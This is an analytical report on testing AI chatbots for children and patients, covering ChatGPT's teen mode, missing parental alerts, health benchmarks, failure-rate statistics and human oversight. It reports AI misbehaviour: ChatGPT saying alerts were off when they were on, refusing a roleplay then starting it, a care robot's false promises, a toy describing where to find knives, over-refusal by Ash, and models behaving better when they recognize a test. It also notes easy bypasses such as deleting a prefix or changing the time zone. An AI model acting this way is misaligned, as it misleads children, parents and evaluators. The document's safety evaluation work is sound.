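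Other protections were easy to get around. A pupil could leave the tutoring mode during Study Hours by deleting a short prefix from the message, or avoid Quiet Hours by changing the device's time zone. With the tutoring mode off, a homework reminder appeared in 91% of runs, and ChatGPT then completed the assignment every time. Before the launch, it had completed the assignment in about 80% of runs. Testers saw two break reminders in nearly 2,000 prompts. ChatGPT once said it wouldn't play out a scene in which a woman threatened herself with a gun, then began the scene in the next sentence. It also kept its friendly manner. When a tester mentioned that friends thought the tester talked to ChatGPT too much, it answered, "You don't have to stop talking to me", as it had before the launch.

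The most serious findings concern crises. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the 390 mental-health prompts called for a crisis resource. The answers to these prompts changed as follows:

| Content of the answer | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Specific medical or mental-health professional | 68% | 58% |
| General medical resource | 46% | 37% |
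| At least one of these | 77% | 74% |
| Advice to involve a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The finding that ChatGPT missed more than one in four referrals comes from the fourth row. That row counts an answer as a miss if it tells a girl to talk to her mother but names no hotline or medical help, so fewer teenagers went without any direction than the figure suggests. But the share of answers that named a hotline fell steeply for some conditions, from 63% to 3% on prompts about depression. On prompts about suicide and self-harm, it fell from 88% to 77%.

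ChatGPT also asked far fewer questions after the launch. Before it, nearly every answer to a crisis prompt contained a question, often to check whether the teenager was in immediate danger, but afterward only 13% did. The newer answers were about half as long, which probably helps a frightened reader, but they used harder words. The reading level of the matched answers rose from about eighth grade to tenth grade.

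It is unclear whether the teen mode caused these changes. ChatGPT adopted new models in August, so comparing July with September can't separate their effect from that of the new settings. *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports that OpenAI told Axios its own, larger data show that minors were shown more hotline information over the period. That could be true even if each answer became less likely to include a hotline, because the total also rises when more teenagers ask about a crisis.

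### The missing alerts

To test the alerts, Common Sense Media created more than a dozen new accounts and linked each one to a parent's account. Testers then posed as teenagers in crisis for a few minutes to an hour, talking explicitly about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating from the start. None of the parent accounts received an alert.

OpenAI objects that alerts only start working a few hours after the accounts are linked, and that much of the testing took place before then. Common Sense Media answers that some accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. It doesn't say how many were in each group, so one or two of the failures could be genuine, or nearly all of them. Even if OpenAI is right, the delay was a problem for families. OpenAI mentioned it on its help page only after reviewing a draft of the findings.

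Two older accounts did produce alerts, two each. Before the launch, the alerts came three hours and three days after the first crisis message. After it, both came within an hour of testing on the topic. Common Sense Media concludes that alerts depend on a long history of sensitive conversations and not on how serious a message is. The evidence doesn't settle this, because the older accounts had weeks of such conversations but had also existed for weeks, so their age could explain the alerts. Testers could separate the two explanations by linking new accounts, using them only for homework for a month, and then sending a single explicit message.

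Common Sense Media also tried to trigger ChatGPT's age prediction. On several accounts registered to 19-year-olds, testers sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days about lockers, puberty and middle-school homework, and said they were 13. ChatGPT's replies acknowledged the stated age, but it never switched to the teen mode. OpenAI told Axios that it deliberately requires several signals, that a prediction can take up to two weeks, and that users get some weaker protections in the meantime. The test was therefore too short to show that the prediction never works. But two weeks is a long time for a 13-year-old in crisis, and it is hard to see why a user who gives that age should have to wait for the full protections.

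Common Sense Media takes money from OpenAI and other companies whose products it rates, as ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) reports. If the funding influenced the test, it is more likely to have made the rating milder than harsher.

A larger limitation is that no teenagers took part. The testers were adults with scripts, so the test shows what ChatGPT does with certain messages, but not how often real teenagers send them, whether they would call a hotline, or what their parents would do with an alert. This probably affected the age test most, because the age prediction relies partly on habits, and testers who send about 140 prompts a day may resemble schoolchildren only in their choice of topics.

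### Toys, other chatbots and a ban

A toy maker knows that its customers are children, so it can't blame age estimation. In November 2025, the American consumer group U.S. PIRG reported that Kumma, a talking teddy bear from the company FoloToy, had told testers where to find knives and matches and discussed sexual fetishes in longer conversations. The bear ran on a general-purpose OpenAI model. FoloToy suspended sales, then resumed them after a safety review. Common Sense Media warned against AI toy companions in January 2026, and its *Youth AI Safety Institute* lists AI toys as an unacceptable risk. Adults ran these tests too, and a five-year-old may raise topics that no adult would think to try.

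The institute also rates Grok and Meta AI as unacceptable and Claude as a moderate risk. It rated Google's versions of Gemini for children under 13 and for teenagers both "high risk", so a separate children's version does not guarantee safety. These ratings are a poor basis for ranking the products, because the institute reviewed them at different times and a single severe failure can decide a rating.

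Products built for a narrower purpose can protect children better. Common Sense Media's *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* (2026) covers more than 3,100 exchanges with five therapy apps. In apps designed for teenagers, an explicit disclosure led to a phone call to a parent or guardian within 15 minutes, though the report rates one of the most popular apps unacceptable. Fast alerts are therefore possible, although a small app can staff them more easily than a service with over a billion users.

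After several lawsuits, Character.AI instead announced a ban on open-ended chats for users under 18, to take effect by November 25, 2025 (Fortune, 2025). Until then, it guessed ages from the characters people chose and limited suspected minors to two hours, according to EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push*. Under the ban, minors could still create images and read their old chats. Because they could keep accounts without being able to chat, the minors' accounts that the company still had when it went bankrupt don't prove that the ban failed.

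A ban on minors keeps companion chatbots from drawing known minors into sexual or obsessive relationships, which filters have often failed to prevent. It doesn't protect minors who pass as adults, and Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) describes early doubts about the age checks. Some excluded teenagers will also move to products with weaker protections.

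### Who writes the benchmark questions?

Several benchmarks test models with children's questions, but adults wrote or selected most of the questions. *MinorBench* (2025), by a Singapore government team, contains 299 questions that a model should refuse to answer for a child. The team wrote the questions itself, drawing on how pupils at a middle school had used a chatbot. The 200 prompts in *Safe-Child-LLM* (2025), by Jiao's group, come from existing collections of hostile prompts, which were designed mostly for adult users. *YouthSafe* (2025) comes closest to young people's experience, because its list of risks draws partly on real chats between young people and chatbots.

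A model wrote the dialogues in Zhang's age-detection benchmark. Fifty people, all aged 20 to 30, judged a sample of them and were correct about 73% of the time, so people also find it hard to recognize a minor from text. Stewart and colleagues used real children's voices, but from old recordings in which no child was trying to pass as an adult.

Benchmarks that mainly reward refusal can also favor the wrong behavior, because a model would score well even if it refused to help a teenager whose friend had overdosed. OpenAI has begun publishing its own under-18 evaluations, which cover difficult cases of self-harm, eating disorders and violence. OpenAI writes these tests and runs them on its own models, so they are most useful for comparing those models over time.

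### When telling a parent is dangerous

One of the invented teenagers in the alert test was Amara, a suicidal 14-year-old whose mother is dead and whose father abuses her. She warned ChatGPT that her father would kill her if it contacted him. Common Sense Media counted the missing alert on her accounts as a failure. But if the linked parent were her father, an alert could put her in more danger than no alert. A teenager whose parents would throw them out for being gay faces a similar risk if an alert leads the parents to ask why they are distressed. Tech Edition (2025) noted that OpenAI's original announcement of the alerts didn't explain what happens when the parent is the threat.

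Most parents are not a threat to their child, and many would want to know that their child was planning suicide even if the child had begged the chatbot not to tell them. A parent can lock away medicines, stay in the room and call a doctor, none of which a chatbot can do. When there is an immediate danger to life, an alert is usually worth the loss of privacy. The case for an alert is much weaker when a conversation is sad or embarrassing, because teenagers who expect their parents to hear about it may stop asking for help. OpenAI sends parents a short description without the transcript, which is a sensible compromise, though Common Sense Media reasonably argues that an alert should at least give the time of the conversation.

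Before teenagers confide in a chatbot, they also need to know whether it can alert their parents. In one test conversation on a 16-year-old's account, ChatGPT said it wouldn't contact parents, although alerts were switched on. This is similar to the care robot that promised reminders it couldn't give, but here the false promise could expose a child to a violent parent.

Human reviewers could help if they had the authority to alert someone other than a parent, such as a crisis service. Teenagers could also choose in advance who should be alerted. OpenAI already offers adults a feature called Trusted Contact, which lets them pick one person who may receive a warning if ChatGPT detects a serious risk of suicide. A version for teenagers would let them choose an aunt or a school counselor, but they would need to have an adult they trust and set it up before a crisis.

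## What should testing show before release?

Outsiders discovered the missing parental alerts, the toy company's open database and the care robot's false promises in products people could already use. The developers could have found all three earlier, but only with different tests. Before release, testing should show how often a product fails the people who will use it, and how much harm those failures could do.

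The table lists five kinds of test that developers can use, from least to most realistic, and shows what each can detect about the three harms.

| Test | Invented facts | Bias | Misuse of personal data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | Errors on the facts the questions cover | Different answers for different patients, if testers vary the patient | Memorized records, if testers try to draw them out |
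| Graded conversations | Errors and omissions that graders know to look for | The same, plus effects of spelling and tone | Requests for details the chatbot doesn't need |
| Simulated users | Errors that build up over many messages | Agreement with a user's prejudices or false beliefs | Pressure on a user to reveal more |
| Trials with real people | Errors that people believe and act on | Changes in people's own judgment | Whether people understand what they agree to share |
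| Limited release with monitoring | Errors too rare for the other tests | Gaps between groups, if users share their age or condition | Leaks and staff misuse in the working product |

None of the first four tests would have revealed the toy company's open database. Finding such a flaw takes an ordinary security audit of the servers, which should happen before any child uses the product.

### Exam questions and graded conversations

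Software can mark thousands of medical exam questions in minutes, and a low score is a good reason not to release a health product. A high score proves little, because in Bean's trial the models' exam scores did not predict how well people did when using those models.

HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, tests models on 5,000 health conversations instead of exam questions. Models wrote most of the conversations. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which presents a Chinese counterpart, 262 physicians wrote HealthBench's 48,562 criteria for judging the answers, with a median of 11 per conversation. A *model judge* (a model that grades another model's answers) determines which criteria an answer meets, and each of those adds or subtracts points. The score is the points earned divided by the maximum.

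Suppose a parent asks about a toddler's fever. The physicians award 10 points for telling the parent when to seek emergency care, 7 for asking the child's weight and 3 for clear language. An answer that meets the first and third criteria scores 13 out of 20, or 65%. An answer that meets all three scores 100% even if it recommends ten times the correct dose, because none of the criteria covers the dose.

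Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this weakness in *When Rubrics Fail*. They took answers written by o3, an OpenAI model, had another model plant a single medical error in each, and scored both versions. On HealthBench, the two versions most often tied. Counting each tie as half a win, the original beat the altered version only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Twelve reviewers, including five doctors, checked a sample of the errors and judged that about 80% would change the diagnosis or treatment. They agreed strongly that wrong doses matter, yet wrong doses were among the errors the scores detected least well. A chatbot with an excellent HealthBench score could therefore still recommend a dangerous dose to a parent.

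Farrow and colleagues also tried a program that splits an answer into separate claims and searches for evidence on each. It caught roughly 78% of a sample of planted errors that HealthBench's scoring had missed. But it also flagged at least one claim in 55% of the original answers, and nobody checked how many of those claims were wrong. For now, its main use is probably to show a pharmacist or doctor which sentences to check.

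Physicians also sometimes disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analyzed 60,896 of these judgments in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*. Physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases, and in 25.8% of those about emergency referrals. The model judge agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other, so it is a reasonable substitute for one physician, though a single physician's judgment is an uncertain standard. Disagreement was much more likely when the conversation lacked necessary information, but no more likely when the medicine was uncertain. Test cases that include the necessary information might therefore reduce disagreement a little.

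An average score can also hide occasional terrible answers. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that HealthBench scores fell by a third when researchers looked at worst-case performance. Those models are now old, but worst-case performance still matters because a parent receives a single answer, not an average.

Several newer tests address parts of the problem. *ClinConsensus* sets 30 criteria for each of 2,500 Chinese cases and gives no credit to an answer that meets too few. *GAPS* (2025) argues that HealthBench's criteria have no formal link to the strength of the medical evidence, so it generates its own from clinical guidelines. *First, do NOHARM* measures the harm of doing nothing, so a model can't look safe just by refusing to help. *JHealthBench-L* (2026) adapts HealthBench for Japan, but its 80 cases are not a random sample, so they can't show how often a model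 fails across medicine.

OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, its successor to HealthBench, in 2026 alongside a chatbot for clinicians (The Decoder, *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*). The benchmark has only about two criteria per question, and in Farrow's experiment it distinguished original answers from altered ones barely better than chance.

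### The same answer for different people

Most of these tests grade an answer without considering who will read it. In *Safe for Whom?* (2025), Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues measured how much considering the reader changes safety ratings. They collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to general questions about health and money, based on what people ask on Reddit. Professionals in both fields invented clients with low, medium and high vulnerability. A model judge, OpenAI's o3, then rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, first for a generic user and then for one of these clients.

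For highly vulnerable clients, the average rating fell from about 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe"), although the answers were identical. Ratings of health advice for moderately vulnerable clients fell by about a point. For the least vulnerable clients, ratings stayed the same or rose slightly.

To test whether it would help if users said more about themselves, the researchers added one, three or five personal facts to each question and collected new answers. The rating for highly vulnerable clients rose from 3 to almost 4, which still left a gap of about one point. It made no significant difference whether the added facts were those that professionals considered most important or those that ordinary users said they would mention, and the two lists were nearly the same. But what people say they would mention is a poor guide to what they type, and Bean's participants often left out decisive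 symptoms.

The main weakness is the judge, o3, whose ratings nobody compared with those of experts. It might rate an answer lower because the client is poor, ill and isolated, regardless of the advice. Kempermann and colleagues are somewhat reassured by finding the same pattern across three models and two subjects, but o3 scored all six combinations, so a bias in its ratings would produce the same pattern. A better check would be to have a doctor write an answer for each client. If o3 also gave those answers a 3, it would be reacting to the client's circumstances and not to the advice.

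The size of the drop is therefore uncertain, but a drop is plausible. The standard diet advice that was harmless to a healthy 45-year-old was dangerous to a girl with anorexia. Testers should grade each answer for several kinds of user and report the worst result as well as the average.

### Simulated users and model judges

Simulated users let testers run whole conversations without putting anyone at risk. VERA-MH, an open-source test from the mental health company Spring Health, uses them to check how chatbots respond to people who may be suicidal. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 invented users, 90 of them with some level of risk, and recommends two conversations of up to 30 turns with each. In early versions, the simulated users wrote tidy paragraphs and thanked the chatbot profusely. The developers then instructed them to write more like the people they were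 playing, and to leave if the chatbot stopped being useful.

A model judge then answers up to 35 narrow questions about each conversation, such as whether the chatbot asked directly about suicidal thoughts. Most are yes-or-no questions, so developers can see exactly what went wrong. The ratings cover five areas, including whether the chatbot detected the risk and whether it guided the user to human help. A full test of one company's model costs about $220.

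In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues provide the evidence that clinicians would give similar ratings. Six clinicians rated 90 conversations, with three independently rating each one. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, the clinicians' agreement with each other was 0.77, and the model judge's agreement with their majority view was 0.81. These figures are high for such a difficult task, and the narrow questions probably helped.

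The judge was less reliable on the worst failures. It identified between 77% and 85% of the ratings in which most clinicians saw a high potential for harm, depending on the model used. The clinicians sometimes disagreed with each other too, most often with one choosing the best rating and another the worst. All six worked for Spring Health and had trained together on the questions, so outside clinicians might agree less.

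The simulated users were less convincing than the judge. Clinicians rated the realism of the users' communication at a median of 3 out of 5. The users' openness about suicide matched the developers' instructions in only 36.5% of ratings. This is a serious problem because a chatbot is most likely to miss the risk in someone who only hints at it. The validation used ten simulated users, all adults. The larger version still needs its own validation, and a version for teenagers would be especially useful.

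VERA-MH also scores only the chatbot's text, not pop-up warnings or human review, so a product can be safer than its score suggests. The product can also be more dangerous, because each test conversation starts afresh and the test can't detect harm that builds up over weeks. Like SIM-VAIL, VERA-MH can't show what a real person would do after reading a reply.

### What 3,000 clean tests prove

Suppose a company runs 3,000 independent test conversations and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. To find the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

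(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001

If a chatbot passes all 3,000 tests, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 1 in 1,000. This estimate uses the *rule of three*, a shortcut from medical research. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* explains that if n people show no harm, the upper limit on the rate of harm is about 3/n. With a million conversations a day, the chatbot could still fail 1,000 times a day, though the real number might be much lower or even zero. To bring the limit down to one failure a day, the company would need three million tests without a failure.

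The limit gets worse when testers ask about particular groups:

| How testers divide the 3,000 conversations | Conversations per group | Highest plausible failure rate in each group |
|---|---|---|
| One group | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Four age groups | 750 | 1 in 250 |
| Four age groups, each with five conditions | 150 | 1 in 50 |

A company that reports "no failures in 3,000 tests" may have run only 150 tests for each of 20 groups of users. With no failures in 150 tests, it can be 95% confident that its product fails one group, such as teenagers with diabetes, less than 2% of the time. To be 95% confident about all 20 groups at once, it can claim only that the failure rate for each is below about 4%.

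These calculations assume that testers notice every failure. The weakest model judge in the VERA-MH study missed 23% of high-harm ratings. If a judge missed the same share of failures, the upper limit on the failure rate after 3,000 tests with no detected failures would rise from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 770.

Estimates of a model's failure rate also assume that the tests are independent and resemble real use. Asking 30 questions 100 times each produces 3,000 answers but covers only 30 questions. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) used this design to test how several models responded to questions about suicide. On the six questions that clinicians considered most dangerous, GPT-5.1 answered directly in 13.7% of runs. Nearly all of those answers were to one question, which it answered 81% of the time. Without that question, the rate would have been close to zero.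 Repeating questions is still useful, because models that seem safe on one attempt often give a harmful answer if asked enough times (*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, 2026).

VERA-MH's recommended test includes 180 conversations with users at some risk. If a chatbot passed them all, its failure rate could still be 1 in 60. OpenAI reported in 2025 that about 1.2 million people a week showed signs of suicidal plans or intent in conversations with ChatGPT. One failure in 60 would affect 20,000 of them each week.

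Clean results can still be strong evidence about common failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares a harmful product with another that does harm half as often. Suppose a tester initially considers it equally likely that they have either product, then gets 520 clean answers. If the more harmful product does harm 1% of the time, the chance that it is the one being tested falls from 50% to about 7%. If it does harm 0.1% of the time, the chance falls only to about 43%.

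Skilled testers can learn more from fewer attempts. In one of Kaur's illustrations, an expert's attack would succeed against 90% of unsafe products and 10% of safe ones. One failed attack would then be as strong evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean answers to ordinary prompts about the rarer harm. A psychiatrist who knows how people hide an eating disorder may therefore find more problems than a huge set of routine questions would reveal. But such attacks can't show how often a product would fail in normal use.

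Another approach is to predict rare failures from more common ones. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how likely each of many questions was to draw out a bad answer, then used the highest probabilities to forecast what would happen with up to a thousand times as many questions. They tested behaviors such as helping with dangerous chemistry, so the forecasts may not work as well for questions about a child's asthma attack.

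### Why results expire

A test result applies only to the version of the product that was tested. A new model, a changed instruction or a stricter filter can fix one failure and cause another. For example, ChatGPT became less likely to name a hotline in its answers to teenagers in crisis around the time of its August update.

VERA-MH costs $220 a run, so a company can afford to repeat it after every update. The company can't run a thousand-person trial each time, so it should decide in advance which changes require one. Switching to a new underlying model probably should require a trial, but correcting a spelling mistake should not.

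The testing tools can change as well. Belli and colleagues warn that companies may, without notice, alter the models that play the users or judge the conversations. If a chatbot's score rises between March and September, the judge may have become more lenient. To guard against this, testers can save the old conversations and have the new judge regrade them, or use downloadable models that nobody else can change.

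A model may also recognize a test and behave better than it does in ordinary use, even without a hidden plan to do so. If its training included many artificial conversations about suicide, it may have learned to respond to that style with special care, yet miss the same risk in a teenager's slang. Kaur points out that test results are not independent if they all depend on whether the model has recognized the test. Three thousand answers without a failure might then show only that the model recognizes tests well. Testers can reduce the problem by using real conversations, with the users' consent, and by checking whether failures become more common after release.

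### Trials with children and patients

Only a trial with people can show whether they understand an answer, act on it and end up better or worse. Few products have had such a trial. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (BN, Sherrill and colleagues, 2026) cites a review that found rigorous tests of clinical benefit for only 16% of mental health chatbots built on language models.

Companies may leave children and seriously ill people out of testing to protect them, but if those people use the product after release, they take the same risk without consent or monitoring. Excluding them from testing is ethical only if the company also keeps them from using the product, and age checks often fail to keep children out.

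A safer approach is to increase the risk in steps. Clinicians could first grade the chatbot's replies to old conversations. Teenagers could then use it while a clinician approves each reply before they see it. If that goes well, the clinician could read along and step in only when necessary. An independent board should be able to stop the trial, under rules set before it starts.

American rules for federally funded research are a sensible model, although a company that pays for its own trial may not have to follow them. In general, children can join a study with more than minimal risk only if they stand to benefit directly. A parent must normally give permission, and the child must agree if old enough to understand. An ethics board can waive the parent's permission where requiring it would not protect the child, as in research on abuse, if the board puts another safeguard in place. A legally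 authorized person can consent for an adult with dementia, but researchers should still explain the study to the patient and accept a refusal.

A trial also needs to protect the participants who don't get the chatbot. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes the American drug regulator's view that researchers may give some patients a placebo if delaying treatment does no permanent harm and the patients know their alternatives. Delaying treatment for suicidal teenagers could do permanent harm, so a trial should give all of them normal care and add the chatbot for a randomly chosen half.

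Patients should also help decide what to measure. Zhou and colleagues argue that evaluations need the knowledge of people who have lived with a condition. For example, someone recovering from opioid addiction may see immediately that an answer, though accurate, would shame a person out of seeking treatment.

Even a good trial will be too small to find rare harms. If 300 teenagers take part and none comes to serious harm, the risk could still be 1 in 100.

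### Monitoring a limited release

After a successful trial, a company can release the product to a few thousand people, check the results and then expand. The best example of such checking so far is a study of Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI. Stamatis and colleagues, most of whom work for the company, examined 20,000 conversations from users who had agreed to share them.

Ash has a separate program that looks for signs of suicide or self-harm and displays crisis resources. For the study, a model judge also searched every conversation four times. Two psychologists read the conversations that the judge flagged but the safety program had missed. In the second half of the sample, they read only those the judge had flagged at least three times. They found three cases of self-harm in which the user received no crisis resources, and no such cases of suicide risk. The three cases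 were 0.015% of all conversations and 0.38% of those the judge had flagged.

These rates are far below Ash's failure rates on published tests, and the researchers conclude that companies should rely more on continuous monitoring. The conclusion is sensible, but the comparison is weak evidence for it because the published tests used Ash without its separate safety program and asked questions chosen to be difficult. Most of the real conversations didn't involve suicide.

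One of the tests also overrated caution, because it counted any direct answer to a question about suicide as a failure, even when clinicians had rated the question very low risk. GPT-5 answered all of those low-risk questions, and Ash answered only about 5% of them. A worried parent might find GPT-5 more helpful, although it also answered a third of the questions in the second-highest risk group.

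In the audit, no psychologist read a message if both the safety program and the model judge missed it, so Stamatis and colleagues describe their figure as a lower bound. Psychologists could also read a random sample of unflagged conversations. If they read 300 and found no missed crises, the rule of three would give about 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 100 unflagged conversations contained one.

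A useful incident record would include the product version the person used, what it told them, what they did next and how badly they were harmed. Records should also cover data leaks, complaints of unequal treatment and near misses, such as when a pharmacist catches a wrong dose. Parents, doctors and teachers need a way to report incidents, because the company can see the conversation but usually doesn't learn what happened afterwards, such as a hospital visit.

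Drug regulators know from long experience that reports of harm can be misleading. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that many harms go unreported, while news coverage and lawsuits can produce a sudden rise in reports. Drug companies also have to estimate from sales how many people took a drug, whereas a chatbot company can count its conversations exactly.

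Investigators must also compare the number of reports with the number they would expect without the chatbot. Suppose that each year hospitals admit 50 of every 100,000 teenage girls for an eating disorder. Among 500,000 girls who use a chatbot, about 250 would be admitted each year even if it had no effect. Three hundred admissions would be a reason to investigate, but would not prove that the chatbot caused the extra 50, because girls who are already becoming ill may use it more. Drug researchers face a similar problem when a patient takes a painkiller for chest pain and then has a heart attack. The painkiller can appear to have caused the heart attack even though the disease had already begun.

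Monitoring for bias requires data on users' ages and illnesses, which a company should avoid collecting from everyone. A reasonable compromise would be a panel of volunteers who share their diagnoses, conversations and later medical outcomes with independent researchers. The researchers would report failure rates to the company without handing over the records.

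## How much harm can human oversight prevent?

Even careful testing misses some failures, so many companies also have people check what a model writes. The number of harmful answers these people stop depends on what they can see, what they know about the user and how long they have to decide. Trained doctors often accept a model's mistakes. Checking every answer is also expensive, so companies and regulators are looking for ways to do less of it.

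### What each overseer can see

| Form of oversight | What the overseer sees | What they often lack | When they can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every answer | The conversation, the model's draft and sometimes the medical record | Time, and any fact the model failed to ask for | Before the user sees the answer |
| Review of flagged cases | Whatever a filter selects | Every case the filter misses | Before or after, depending on the product |
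| Live monitoring | The conversation as it happens | Time to look anything up | Usually just after the user has read a reply |
| Later audit | A sample of records, sometimes with outcomes | A chance to prevent the harm in those records | Days or weeks later |
| Parent or carer | The person's behavior, and perhaps some of the conversation | Medical knowledge, and often access to the chat | At once if they are in the room, otherwise whenever they find out |

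A doctor who approves every answer can stop an error before it reaches anyone, but relies on the information the model has collected. If a user never mentions where the pain is, as happened in Bean's trial, the doctor won't know without asking.

A reviewer who approves answers one at a time will also miss most bias. Each decision about a scan may look reasonable by itself, and an auditor can see a gap between rich and poor patients only by comparing hundreds of records. Oversight is itself a risk to privacy, because every reviewer is another person who reads the user's messages.

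Parents and care workers know the user best, but usually know little about medicine or the product. A mother may notice that her daughter has stopped eating lunch, which no reviewer at a company could see. But she can't read her daughter's chats, and the alerts meant to warn her have proved unreliable. In a care home, a worker who hears a robot say it will remind a resident to take medication might reasonably assume that it will.

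### How many harmful answers get through

Suppose that 2% of a health chatbot's answers are harmful, and that reviewers catch 70% of the harmful answers they read. If they read everything, 0.6% of all answers are harmful and still reach users. Now suppose they read only the answers that a filter flags, and that the filter flags 80% of the harmful ones. The reviewers then catch 70% of that 80%, or 56%, so 0.88% get through. In general,

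harmful share that reaches users = h × (1 − f × c)

Here h is the share of answers that are harmful, f is the share of harmful answers that reviewers read, and c is the share of those they catch.

The filter saves a great deal of work. If it also flags 5% of harmless answers by mistake, the two methods compare as follows for 10,000 answers:

| Method | Answers that people read | Harmful answers caught | Harmful answers that reach users |
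|---|---|---|---|
| Review of everything | 10,000 | 140 | 60 |
| Review of flagged answers | 650 | 112 | 88 |

At a minute per answer, that is 167 hours of reading against 11.

Reviewers will probably catch a larger share of the harmful answers they read if they read only flagged ones, because people miss things more often when they are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for certain objects in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the objects when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in a hundred did. In the example, one answer in 50 is harmful in the full pile, compared with about one in four in the flagged pile. If this makes reviewers of flagged answers more alert, and they catch 90% of the harmful ones instead of 70%, then 0.56% of all answers are harmful and get through. That is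 slightly better than reading everything, and takes a fifteenth of the reading. Judging medical text is very different from searching pictures, so the size of this effect is a guess.

Reviewers can also make harmless answers harmful. If they did this to just 1% of the 9,800 harmless answers, full review would leave 158 harmful answers instead of 60, which is not much better than the 200 left with no review.

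### Doctors who accept wrong advice

*Automation bias* is people's tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when they have reason to doubt it. Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomized trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had taken 20 hours of training in using AI, which included how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each worked through six written cases with advice from GPT-4o. Half got correct advice on every case, and the other half got advice with deliberate errors in three cases.

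The doctors given correct advice averaged 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Only half of the cases contained errors, so the loss on those cases was probably about twice as large.

The trial was small and had no group of doctors working without AI, so it can't show whether doctors with a flawed assistant do worse than doctors on their own. The assistant was also wrong far more often than a good product would be. That might make the result too pessimistic, but it could equally be too optimistic, because doctors have more reason to be suspicious of an assistant that is wrong half the time than of one that is wrong once a month.

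Experienced reviewers are better at rejecting an AI's wrong suggestions, but they still accept many of them. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists were correct 82% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 46% of the time when it was wrong. The least experienced were correct 20% of the time when it was wrong. These suggestions were simple categories, whereas a language model also gives fluent reasons, which may make its errors harder to reject.

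A reviewer may add little even without automation bias. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. Working together tended to help when the people were better than the AI at the task and to hurt when the AI was better. This matters more as models improve. In OpenAI's own comparison, physicians already rated a model's written answers above those of other physicians, so a doctor who checks such answers from the text alone may sometimes replace a good one with a worse one. A doctor who has examined the patient, or can telephone them, has information the model lacks and can add much more.

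### Supervised systems that did well

In the largest success so far, the model checked the clinicians' work, reversing the usual roles. Penda Health, which runs low-cost clinics in Nairobi, built a tool called AI Consult on GPT-4o. The tool read the clinician's notes during a visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal, with red for a likely serious mistake. The clinician made every decision. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom and colleagues, 2025), by a team from Penda and OpenAI, compared clinicians with and without the tool over 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Independent physicians rated a sample of 5,666 visits and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

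The benefit to patients is less certain. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that chance could easily explain. The tool also needed active management. Clinicians at first left a large share of red warnings unresolved, and that share fell by about half after Penda coached them and tracked their responses.

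Penda's design avoids much automation bias because the clinician forms a view before the model comments. It also fails more safely, because if the tool misses a mistake, the patient gets the care they would have got anyway. A false alarm could still lead a clinician to change a correct decision. But the design needs a clinician present, and a teenager using a companion app or a parent looking for advice at nine in the evening doesn't have one.

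Google's research system AMIE interviews patients by text. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), Vedadi and colleagues tested a version instructed not to give individual medical advice. It took the patient's history, then sent a summary, a proposed diagnosis and a draft message to a primary care physician, who could edit them before the patient received anything. In 60 scenarios with actors as patients, raters judged AMIE's interviews and proposed plans better than those of nurse practitioners, physician assistants and physicians who worked under the same restriction. Supervising AMIE also took physicians less time than full text consultations had taken in earlier research. The human clinicians normally give advice as they go, so the test understates how well they do in their usual way of working.

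In a 2026 follow-up, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur and colleagues had 100 real patients, all adults, chat with AMIE before an urgent care appointment at an American academic hospital. A supervisor watched every conversation live and never had to stop one. By the rule of three, the true rate of conversations that need stopping could still be as high as 3%. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the eventual diagnosis in 90% of cases, but physicians' treatment plans were more practical and cost-effective than AMIE's.

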